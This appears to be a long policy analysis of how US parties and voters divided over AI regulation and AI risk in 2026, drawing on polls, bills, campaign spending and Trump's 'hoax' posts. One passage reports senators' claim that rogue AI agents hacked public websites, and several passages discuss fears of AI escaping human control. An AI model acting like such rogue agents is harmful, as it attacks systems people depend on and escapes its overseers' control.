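Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, whereas in 2024 they had more. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, measured how many people had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence. In 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%.

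People who are asked about "the U.S. government" presumably think of whoever is running it. The parties swapped sides in the same way on whether the federal government has too much power, so the shift doesn't need an explanation specific to AI. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, this gap will probably reverse again.

AIPI's June poll offers an unintended test of this explanation. It asked the same people about government safety checks on advanced AI in several ways, some of which referred to what Trump's government was already doing or considering:

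| The check | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing that the federal government has been arranging with AI companies | 56% | 65% | −9 |
| A formal review that White House officials are considering | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| A required review instead of a voluntary one | 70% | 62% | 8 |
| A formal review like the one for new drugs, instead of relying mostly on companies | 76% | 64% | 12 |

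Republican support hardly changed. Democratic support varied by 20 points, and was lowest for the testing that the administration already had under way. The first two questions asked people to support or oppose a policy, while the last two asked them to choose between approaches, but that difference should have affected Republicans' answers too. Many Democrats seem to want someone to check these systems, but to become wary when Trump is the one doing it.

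This also helps explain the large gap on regulation in Annenberg's surveys. In February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* reports on a similar question that did not involve judging the government's record. In that survey, 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted more regulation to limit AI's potential harm to society. This 4-point gap is a better guide to how far the parties disagree about regulation itself, although Navigator's question prompted people to think about harm.

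Confidence in AI companies has also begun to divide by party. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026 the figures were 53% and 65%. A change of president explains this shift less directly. Democrats may expect a Republican government to let the companies do as they like, in which case the gap should shrink when the government changes. Or they may have come to see the companies as Trump's allies, a view that could last longer. The gap on companies is a more worrying sign of sorting than the other gap on trust, though it is no larger.

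### Europe, China and working with other countries

Democrats and Republicans also differ on whom they trust to regulate AI. In March 2025, according to Pew Research Center, 54% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to do so. The gap in trust in the EU should be steadier than the gap in trust in the US, because American elections don't change who runs the EU.

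Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a similar division in a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters. About six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

AIPI found a smaller difference, with 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in favour of shared safety standards for the most advanced AI. Its question compared these standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, which may have reassured some Republicans, or Fox's alternative of acting independently may have attracted them. Either way, support for an international agreement is lower than for safety tests at home, and more Republicans are against it.

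Rivalry with China is a common argument for developing AI quickly. In Pew's March 2025 survey, 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrusted China to regulate AI. In AIPI's poll, about three-quarters of each party prioritized keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies over giving developers the freedom to innovate. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support export controls on AI software and hardware for countries such as China and Russia (72% to 61%).

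Most Republicans favored safety reviews even when a poll question mentioned the argument about staying ahead of foreign competitors. AIPI asked voters to choose between helping American companies develop AI quickly, without new reviews, and having the government check advanced models for serious risks before release. Among Republicans, 62% chose the safety review and 23% chose speed. Among Democrats, the figures were 74% and 18%.

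### Data centres and electricity bills

Data centres are among the AI issues that most clearly divide voters by party. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans opposed building new ones in their area, while 17% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were in favour. The rest had no view either way. Opponents outnumbered supporters in both parties. By the summer, opposition among the public overall had risen by about 12 points.

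The difference probably comes partly from the older disagreement over the environment. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and water, and Democrats were already much more likely than Republicans to worry about that kind of harm. In Annenberg's summer survey, the parties differed more over harm to the environment than over jobs or privacy. But Democrats were also more worried about household bills, which are not a traditional environmental concern. In the winter survey, 45% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on utility costs.

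Opposition to a data centre is poor evidence of worry about AI risk, since someone may object only to the noise or the loss of farmland. The two could become linked if politicians who oppose data centres also warn about losing control of AI, but pollsters have so far asked about them separately.

### Support for particular rules

Most voters in both parties support rules for AI when pollsters describe the rules one at a time. In Fox's May poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. In an AIPI poll, 68% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans supported a bill to protect AI company employees who report safety problems. The poll's description of the bill named its sponsors, Republican senator Chuck Grassley and Democratic senator Chris Coons, which may have helped to keep support similar across the parties.

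Democrats and Republicans also disagreed little about state laws. AIPI found that 73% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans thought states should be able to regulate AI, either permanently or until Congress passes its own law. Another 16% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans said states should not regulate AI at all. Few voters in either party therefore supported preemption, in which the federal government blocks state laws, at least when Congress had not passed a law to replace them.

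A temporary ban divided voters by party more than any other rule described here. AIPI asked voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's until further research proves it safe. Majorities in both parties chose the ban, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. That 17-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the headline figure reflects how few people want no rules at all more than it reflects enthusiasm for a ban. When AIPI asked people to choose between the same ban and mandatory safety measures, only 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose the ban, while 64% and 69% preferred the safety measures. Quoting the first result without the second overstates support for a halt to AI development. The two results also suggest that the parties differ more as the remedy becomes more drastic, though two questions are limited evidence.

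### Pollsters disagree about which party voters prefer

Polls differ on which party leads on AI, which suggests that neither owns the issue. The Washington Times (2026) describes an NBC News poll from early March in which Republicans led by 1 point. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll from mid-September in which they led by 2 points, within the margin of error. Two weeks later, Democrats led by 13 points in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026).

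| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Lead | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, in The Washington Times | 27 February–3 March | 19% | 20% | Republicans by 1 | Neither 33%, about the same 24% |
| Fox News, in Balara | 17–20 April | 51% | 46% | Democrats by 5 | – |
| Daniller and colleagues | 6–12 July | 21% | 24% | Republicans by 3 | Neither 51% |
| New York Times/Siena, in Rothschild | Published 15 September | 40% | 42% | Republicans by 2 | – |
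| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 29 September | 42% | 29% | Democrats by 13 | No difference 13%, no opinion 16% |

Much of the disagreement between the polls comes from how hard each pollster pushed people to choose a party. Only 39% picked one in the NBC poll, compared with 97% in the Fox poll. When a poll makes it easy to decline, most people don't pick a party on AI. In the July poll, far more people agreed with neither party on AI than on the budget deficit, where 33% did. Only 9% strongly agreed with the Republicans on AI, and 8% with the Democrats.

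Other polls show the same reluctance. In *Views of AI and Data Centers*, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 25% trusted Republicans more. In *Party Handling of Issues*, a poll of adult citizens, the figures were 18% and 20%, and nearly everyone else said the parties were about the same or that they weren't sure. But the same people preferred the Democrats on the environment by 41% to 23%.

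Voters who have to choose a party on AI may pick the one they generally prefer. That would fit the Quinnipiac result, where the Democrats' 13-point lead on AI was almost identical to their 12-point lead in the race for the House. It doesn't fit the New York Times/Siena poll, where Democrats trailed slightly on AI but led on every other issue, including the economy and immigration by 7 points each.

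The two polls may have differed because of events between them. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on interviews with 1,074 likely voters on 16, 17 and 20 September, also gives Democrats a "significant advantage". Both polls with clear Democratic leads came after the Siena poll and after Trump had begun attacking people who warn about AI. But Siena asked about trust and Quinnipiac asked about doing a better job, so the timing is at most suggestive.

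Groups of voters can also differ widely even when the overall result is nearly tied. In the Siena poll, Republicans led on AI by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. They led by 14 among men and trailed by 6 among women.

Most voters have also not cared enough about AI to form a firm view of the parties. When Daniller and colleagues asked people in July to name the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss, 2% named technology or AI. Voters can change such weakly held opinions quickly once leaders give them a reason.

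Annenberg's winter survey suggests that it might take little to split voters by party on AI. The survey asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat Trump defeated in 2024, would have done a better job than him on each of eight issues. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. Annenberg points out that this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and that AI had the most people answering "about the same". But the gap on prescription drug prices was only a point wider, and even on the economy it was 75 points. Voters who had trouble telling the parties apart on AI had much less trouble when the question named Trump.

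## Who in each party wants AI restrained, and who opposes it?

Members of Congress divided over climate about ten years before voters did, so politicians' positions on AI may be an early sign of where voters are heading. By autumn 2026 most leading Democrats wanted the government to slow down or control the most powerful AI systems, though they disagreed about how. Among Republicans, President Trump and the House leadership opposed new laws, while some senators, a few House members and the populist right wanted them.

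### The fight over state AI laws

The clearest recorded vote on AI came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, explain that states that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI projects. Seventeen Republican governors publicly opposed the moratorium, as did state legislators and attorneys general from both parties.

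The vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. House Republicans had passed a version of the moratorium that spring without any Democratic votes. Ted Cruz of Texas, its main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it had clearly lost. Some senators opposed the moratorium for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Republican Marsha Blackburn, for example, wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians. Senators with quite different aims also voted the same way in the 95 to 0 vote before the Kyoto climate talks.

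After Republican leaders failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, Trump tried to restrict state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed either judges or Congress to agree with it.

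The best-known state laws on AI risk came from Democratic-controlled states. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. Texas, where Republicans control the legislature, passed a narrower law in 2025 that bans AI systems designed to encourage crime or self-harm. Republican states have been willing to regulate AI, but these examples suggest they are more concerned about specific abuses than about losing control of AI.

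### Republicans who want limits

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is probably the most prominent Republican in Congress on AI risk. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that he is investigating AI's "existential risk". He and Democrat Richard Blumenthal have a bill that would require the federal government to evaluate AI systems, and in September 2026 they wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their argument that rogue AI agents had hacked public websites and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

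Hawley also belongs to a populist wing of the party that distrusts large technology companies. Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, is its best-known figure outside Congress. On 15 September he and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, appeared at a Washington conference on the dangers of AI (Janssen 2026, *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*). This wing has an audience but little organisation. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a guide to the groups trying to influence AI policy, found that the populists had no campaign committees of their own in the 2026 elections.

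John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, wants something narrower. He told reporters in September that AI posed "potential consequential risks" and that guardrails for the most advanced models made sense to him. But he also asked for a "light touch", mentioned the race with China and complained that some people always talk about the worst case (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Thune had worked on AI legislation for years before that month's warnings from AI company employees, so his interest is probably not just a reaction to them.

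In the House, Republicans Nathaniel Moran of Texas, Jay Obernolte of California and Celeste Maloy of Utah have each worked with Democrats on an AI bill. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, went further than most, saying that a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up.

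### The Republican case for speed

Trump wants the United States to build AI and data centres faster and to regulate them less. The main reason he gives is competition with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in September, the same month he called predictions of an AI takeover a hoax.

By September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were all calling for the industry to slow down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that if they believed in slowing down, they could do it themselves without asking Washington to force their competitors to do the same. Many venture capitalists who support Trump suspect that the largest companies want rules that would protect them from smaller rivals.

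Sacks's argument is stronger against the companies than against regulation. A company that slowed down alone would probably lose customers and researchers to its competitors, so it could sincerely want a rule that applied to everyone. The same rule might also keep new competitors out. It is therefore hard to infer the companies' motives from their request for regulation, and the risk could be real whatever those motives are.

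House Speaker Mike Johnson repeated Sacks's point and rejected an emergency moratorium on AI development. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but that Congress should not rush into rules it didn't understand. Instead he proposed a meeting between Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies. Johnson, who has said he has never used a chatbot, argued that Congress lacked the companies' expertise. He did not rule out a law, telling reporters that "we may need to do something".

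This position is milder than Trump's, but it had much the same effect. The House began a six-week recess before the November elections without acting on AI safety.

### Democrats: a ban, safety tests or caution

Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want the strictest limits. They propose to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause the development of advanced AI. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. At the September conference, Casar called for a ban on systems "too powerful for humans to control".

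Sanders argues that the country should act before AI causes a disaster on the scale of 9/11 or Chernobyl (Leubsdorf, 2026, *Trump's adamant AI stance*). He also objects to billionaires making decisions about the technology for everyone else, and at the conference he told AI executives to stop pouring money into elections. His objection to billionaires' control would appeal to many people who have never thought about superintelligence, but it also ties AI risk to an older left-wing campaign against concentrated wealth.

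More Democrats in Congress seem to favour testing, reporting or official approval for advanced systems. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota has worked with Thune on a bill, and Ted Lieu of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts have each written one with a Republican. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded that OpenAI allow federal safety reviews of its models. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump to seek an agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping, to slow AI development.

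House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called in September for slower AI development but did not say which law would achieve it. According to Basu, Democrats agree that the problem is urgent but disagree about how to address it.

Democrats who worry that regulation would hurt growth have been less outspoken recently. The best example on record is California Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a bill requiring safety precautions for the largest AI models. He signed a milder law a year later. For *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, Winsor (2026) asked five Democratic strategists why party leaders had done so little, and they blamed campaign money, timid leadership and pro-business instincts. All five wanted the party to be more aggressive, so they may have been too quick to dismiss sincere doubts about regulation.

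There could be more of these cautious Democrats than public statements suggest. In 2009, 44 House Democrats voted against a cap on carbon dioxide that their leaders supported. Congress has not yet held a comparable vote on AI, so members who are uneasy about strict rules haven't had to say so.

### What the bills would require

By December 2026, Congress had several serious proposals on AI risk but had passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the three newest: the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act.

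| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Create a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI | Introduced in 2025; sponsors were still asking for a vote in September 2026 |
| Thune–Klobuchar | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Make companies test for catastrophic risks, report them and accept federal oversight | Thune hoped to reintroduce it "soon" in mid-September |
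| "Kill switch" bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require a way for a person to shut an AI system down | Lieu was seeking support in September |
| FRONTIER Act, original | Trahan (D), Obernolte (R) | Set up a general federal framework for the most advanced AI | Introduced by July 2026 as H.R. 9925 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | Let a federal regulator block dangerous models, with independent organisations checking them | Published by early December |
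| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet federal safety standards | Discussion draft in December |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Announced in December |

All three December proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing loss of control. It would let officials limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. But most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, a long time given how quickly AI is improving.

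The three December proposals would also preempt state law much less than earlier ones, and none of them overrides stronger state laws. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies, federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That draft looks like a bargain that would give safety advocates federal rules and give the industry a single set of rules to follow.

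The three newest proposals also have only one Republican sponsor between them, while each of the first four in the table had a leading sponsor from each party. Obernolte is not a sponsor of the new FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. The drop in Republican sponsors may just reflect the timing. Democrats had won the November elections by then and had less need to compromise, and every bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January. The sponsors of any bills that are reintroduced will be a better guide to Republican support.

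### Governors reverse course on data centres

Governors of both parties moved against data centres in 2026, after years of competing to attract them. Greg Abbott of Texas, a strong Trump supporter in a close race for re-election, ordered a moratorium and urged state regulators to stop issuing permits. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania welcomed Amazon's 2025 plan to spend $20 billion on data centres in his state, but later acted to slow their development. Three other Democratic governors whom Leubsdorf names as possible presidential candidates also acted to slow development: Newsom, Andy Beshear of Kentucky and JB Pritzker of Illinois.

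Abbott's reversal is particularly telling because it put him at odds with the president. But politicians who oppose data centres, like voters who do, are not necessarily worried about AI risk. Rogers is a rare Republican who called for both slower AI development and a pause in building data centres.

Republicans in Congress preferred protecting electricity customers to stopping data-centre construction. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat running against Senator Jon Husted in Ohio, accused him of championing data centres. Husted responded with a bill that would make states consider standards to protect households from higher electricity bills. Democrats said its enforcement was too weak.

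### Who received the campaign money

The AI industry and its critics both spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry's side, wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind it.

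Both networks have one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. By July Leading the Future had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats, according to figures from Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter on technology and politics. The Republican share of its supportive spending was therefore:

9.3 ÷ (9.3 + 7.2) ≈ 56%

That is close to the 62% of oil and gas companies' donations that went to Republicans in 1990, before the energy industry sided heavily with the party.

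Leading the Future had also spent $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans. But almost all of this money went into a Democratic primary, against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write the RAISE Act, so it was hardly an attack on the party. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

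Leading the Future spent about $10 million more in the general election, mostly on safe seats. CNBC had earlier counted primary wins for 25 of the 28 candidates the group supported. Such a record is weak evidence of a group's influence if most of the candidates were going to win anyway. White (2026) makes the same criticism of the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PACs used the same tactic, in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

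Gage counts $27.9 million in spending by pro-industry AI groups up to 6 November and $44.4 million by groups that wanted more safeguards. White's tracker counts spending differently and puts the combined total at $79 million. By Gage's figures, the industry spent less on candidates than its critics did, although it has often had a reputation for outspending them. The results below also come from Gage.

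| Group | Main backers | Whom it supported or opposed | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Technology investors, the Brockmans | Supported candidates of both parties | Lost three competitive races, all with Republican candidates; won mainly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Supported candidates of both parties | Four prominent Democrats won; four of five prominent Republicans lost |
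| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Opposed nine Republicans and one Democrat | All ten lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | A conservative, pro-AI group | Supported three Republicans for the Senate | All three lost |

Leading the Future's largest loss was in South Carolina, where it reportedly spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." In Michigan, the pro-AI Alliance for a Better Future spent about $1 million on Rogers, the candidate who had called for slower development. The group presumably cared more about keeping the seat Republican than about his views on AI.

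A Florida House race also shows how loosely the two sides matched the parties. Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, while Public First backed his Republican opponent, Scott Singer.

The results are poor evidence about what voters thought of AI. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so most Republicans in close races were likely to lose regardless of who advertised for or against them. This applies both to the Republicans Public First supported and to those Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together attacked.

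The groups' strategies matter more for the future of the issue. Public First wants both parties to adopt AI safety. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together want to make taking AI money a political liability and make the Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. If they succeed, voters could come to see AI safety as a Democratic issue, much as they see the environment. Candidates were already moving in that direction. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

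### The White House accord

Trump opposes regulation, but on 29 September 2026 he and AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

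The accord is closer to what Johnson proposed in September than to any of the bills. The president and the companies agreed to it without a vote in Congress, and because it is voluntary, companies can leave it more easily than they could ignore a law. But Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. If so, Trump's government supervises AI companies more closely than his speeches suggest, and some Republicans might accept a law that does little more than make that supervision permanent.

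### The midterms and the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will control them from January 2027. According to Friedman's *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (2026), they took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including seats in Kansas, South Carolina and Texas. They also won the governorship of Texas, where Abbott lost despite his moratorium on data centres. Rogers and Husted also lost their races.

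Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure is probably inflated, as answers to prompted questions often are. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

Hashim nevertheless expects the result to change AI policy. The day after the election, he thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 House members. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a united Democratic Party would need only four Republicans. Hawley and Thune have already shown interest in legislation, and Hashim expects more Republicans to defy Trump after such a heavy defeat. He predicts that in the first months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act.

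Four Republican votes would not be enough if Trump vetoed the bill, because overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. On Hashim's figures, that would require 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members even if every Democrat voted in favour. Before the election, Basu thought agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable until early 2029, whichever party won Congress. The Democrats' victory makes that look too pessimistic, but a strong law still needs either Trump's signature or the votes of far more Republicans than have so far backed one.

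## Did Trump's September 2026 "hoax" posts divide voters by party?

Two weeks after President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, Democrats and Republicans were further apart on AI than they had been in spring. But perhaps half of that widening came before he posted, and the parties still agreed that the government should keep AI under human control. The episode is a natural test of whether elite cues can divide voters on AI as they did on climate, but an imperfect one, because the warnings that provoked Trump reached voters in the same few days as his reply.

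### From the warnings to the posts

A few days before the posts, a senior researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at roughly 10%. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said over the following weekend that he wanted the industry to "pace the frontier", and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed. OpenAI also asked for mandatory national safety requirements.

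Trump replied on Monday 14 September in posts on his social network, Truth Social. He attacked Amodei by name, described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Vice President JD Vance called the companies' request for regulation a "Trojan horse".

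Trump's posts gave Republican voters a very clear cue. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump accused Democrats of stoking panic about AI and grouped it with climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. A Republican who knew nothing about AI could tell from that list which side to take. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, describes another post on 19 September, in which Trump blamed the "Radical Left Dumocrats" and wrote that the hoax had begun with an attack on data centres.

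Some of the message predated Trump's posts. David Sacks had already described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials, and in the week before the posts he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the warnings were a coordinated operation tied to the election. But before September, Trump had mainly argued that America must beat China, which a person can believe while also thinking AI is dangerous. In the September posts, he told his supporters that the danger was made up.

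### Republicans who disagreed in public

More than a dozen Republicans in Congress told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). "It's not a hoax," said Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana talked about "the Terminator risk", by which he meant AI systems becoming something like an independent species that no longer works for people. Representatives Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey, who usually side with Trump, also disagreed with him on the record.

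The dozen or so were only about 5% of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and Tillis was retiring, so he had little to lose. Still, Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota probably spoke for others when he called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". His objection was partly about votes, which suggests that some politicians were following public opinion. In 2010, by contrast, almost every serious Republican challenger for a Senate seat questioned climate science.

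Other Republicans sided with Trump or made a milder version of his claim. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the president only meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Republicans in Congress dismiss the companies' warnings as a money grab. This argument may prove more persuasive to populists, because they can reject the warnings and still distrust large technology companies.

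So Republican voters who followed the news heard at least two messages from their own side. A divided party should change its voters' opinions less than a united one would.

### Polls on the pace of AI

The easiest opinion to compare before and after the posts is whether AI is developing too quickly. YouGov (2026) polled Americans about this for The Economist in early May. YouGov asked again at the end of that month with slightly different wording, and the full results from The Economist/YouGov (2026) give the sample size. Another YouGov (2026) poll followed in late July. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises the best figures from after the posts, which come from AP-NORC. The "no view" column is the remainder after adding up the answers of all adults.

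| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Democrats: too fast | Republicans: too fast | Gap | No view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 9–11 May | – | 77% | 68% | 9 | 0% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 1,604 | 71% | 66% | 5 | 12% |
| YouGov | 25–27 July | 1,559 | 68% | 56% | 12 | 11% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | 76% | 54% | 22 | 1% |

Trump's posts can't explain the gap's whole rise from 5 points in the second row to 22 in the last. The gap had already reached 12 points in the July poll, seven weeks before he posted.

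The last column matters as well. In two of the YouGov polls about one person in nine gave no view, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose an answer. When people can't easily say they are unsure, every other answer becomes more common. One can allow for this by counting only the people who gave a view. In the poll that ended on 1 June, 20% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said the pace was about right. Leaving out the very few who said "too slowly", the shares who said "too quickly" were:

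Democrats: 71 ÷ (71 + 20) ≈ 78%

Republicans: 66 ÷ (66 + 28) ≈ 70%

These are almost the same as the figures from early May, so opinion probably didn't change during May, and the gap that spring was closer to 8 or 9 points than to 5. If the same proportion of each party was unsure in July, the July figures become about 75% for Democrats and 60% for Republicans, a gap of 15 points.

The adjustment also changes which party appears to have moved. In the published figures, Democrats rose 8 points between July and September while Republicans fell 2, which looks like a Democratic reaction against Trump. In the adjusted figures, Democrats stayed between 75% and 78% all year, while Republicans fell from about 70% in spring to 60% in July and 54% in September. The second reading is more convincing because it also explains why the two YouGov polls in May seemed to disagree, but it depends on a guess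 about July.

The gap between the parties has grown since July by 10 points on the published figures and 7 on the adjusted ones. Either increase could be chance. With party groups of the size these pollsters usually reach, the gap would have to grow by about 11 points between the two polls to make chance an unlikely explanation. The growth since spring is harder to explain by chance.

### Why the comparison can't isolate Trump's effect

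Adjusting for unsure answers cannremove the other differences between the two pollsters. YouGov draws its samples from people who sign up to take surveys, while AP-NORC uses a panel that it recruits at random. YouGov reports independents separately, while AP-NORC's July poll grouped independents who lean toward a party with that party, and its September poll presumably did the same. AP-NORC asked about AI "in the U.S.", which may have made some Republicans think of the race with China.

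The AI companies' warnings are a bigger problem for measuring the effect of Trump's posts. Without Trump, news that the people building AI wanted to slow down would probably have made both parties more worried. His posts could therefore have had a larger effect than a small fall in Republican worry suggests, because they may also have cancelled a rise. Democrats may have stayed worried because of the companies' warnings, or because they were reacting against Trump telling them not to worry. Merkley and Stecula found some evidence of a similar backlash on climate, with Republicans reacting against Democrats.

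People had plenty of chances to hear both sides. Shares of Nvidia and other chipmakers fell by more than 3% on the day of the posts, as investors considered a possible slowdown. But a poll taken ten days later can't show which message each person heard first or which one they remembered.

A better test would be for one pollster to ask the same question in August and October, ideally of the same people. Even that would measure only the combined effect of what the companies, the president and his critics said during those two weeks.

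### Worry that AI could end humanity

The pace of development is still not quite AI risk. YouGov's polls on disaster come closer.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is close to the 22-point gap AP-NORC found on the pace of AI, so it is probably not peculiar to one pollster. However, people who think the risks are only somewhat serious may still want much the same laws as those who call them very serious.

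The longest comparison, which starts in 2023, comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end the human race had risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Liberals went from 3 points less likely than conservatives to be concerned to 17 points more likely.

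This is the clearest sign yet that views on AI risk itself are starting to divide by party. It also resembles the early years of the climate split, when Democrats' views changed more than Republicans' did. But a comparison across three years provides almost no evidence about two weeks in September. Liberals had good reasons to become more worried over those three years, including advances in the technology and their dislike of the president promoting it.

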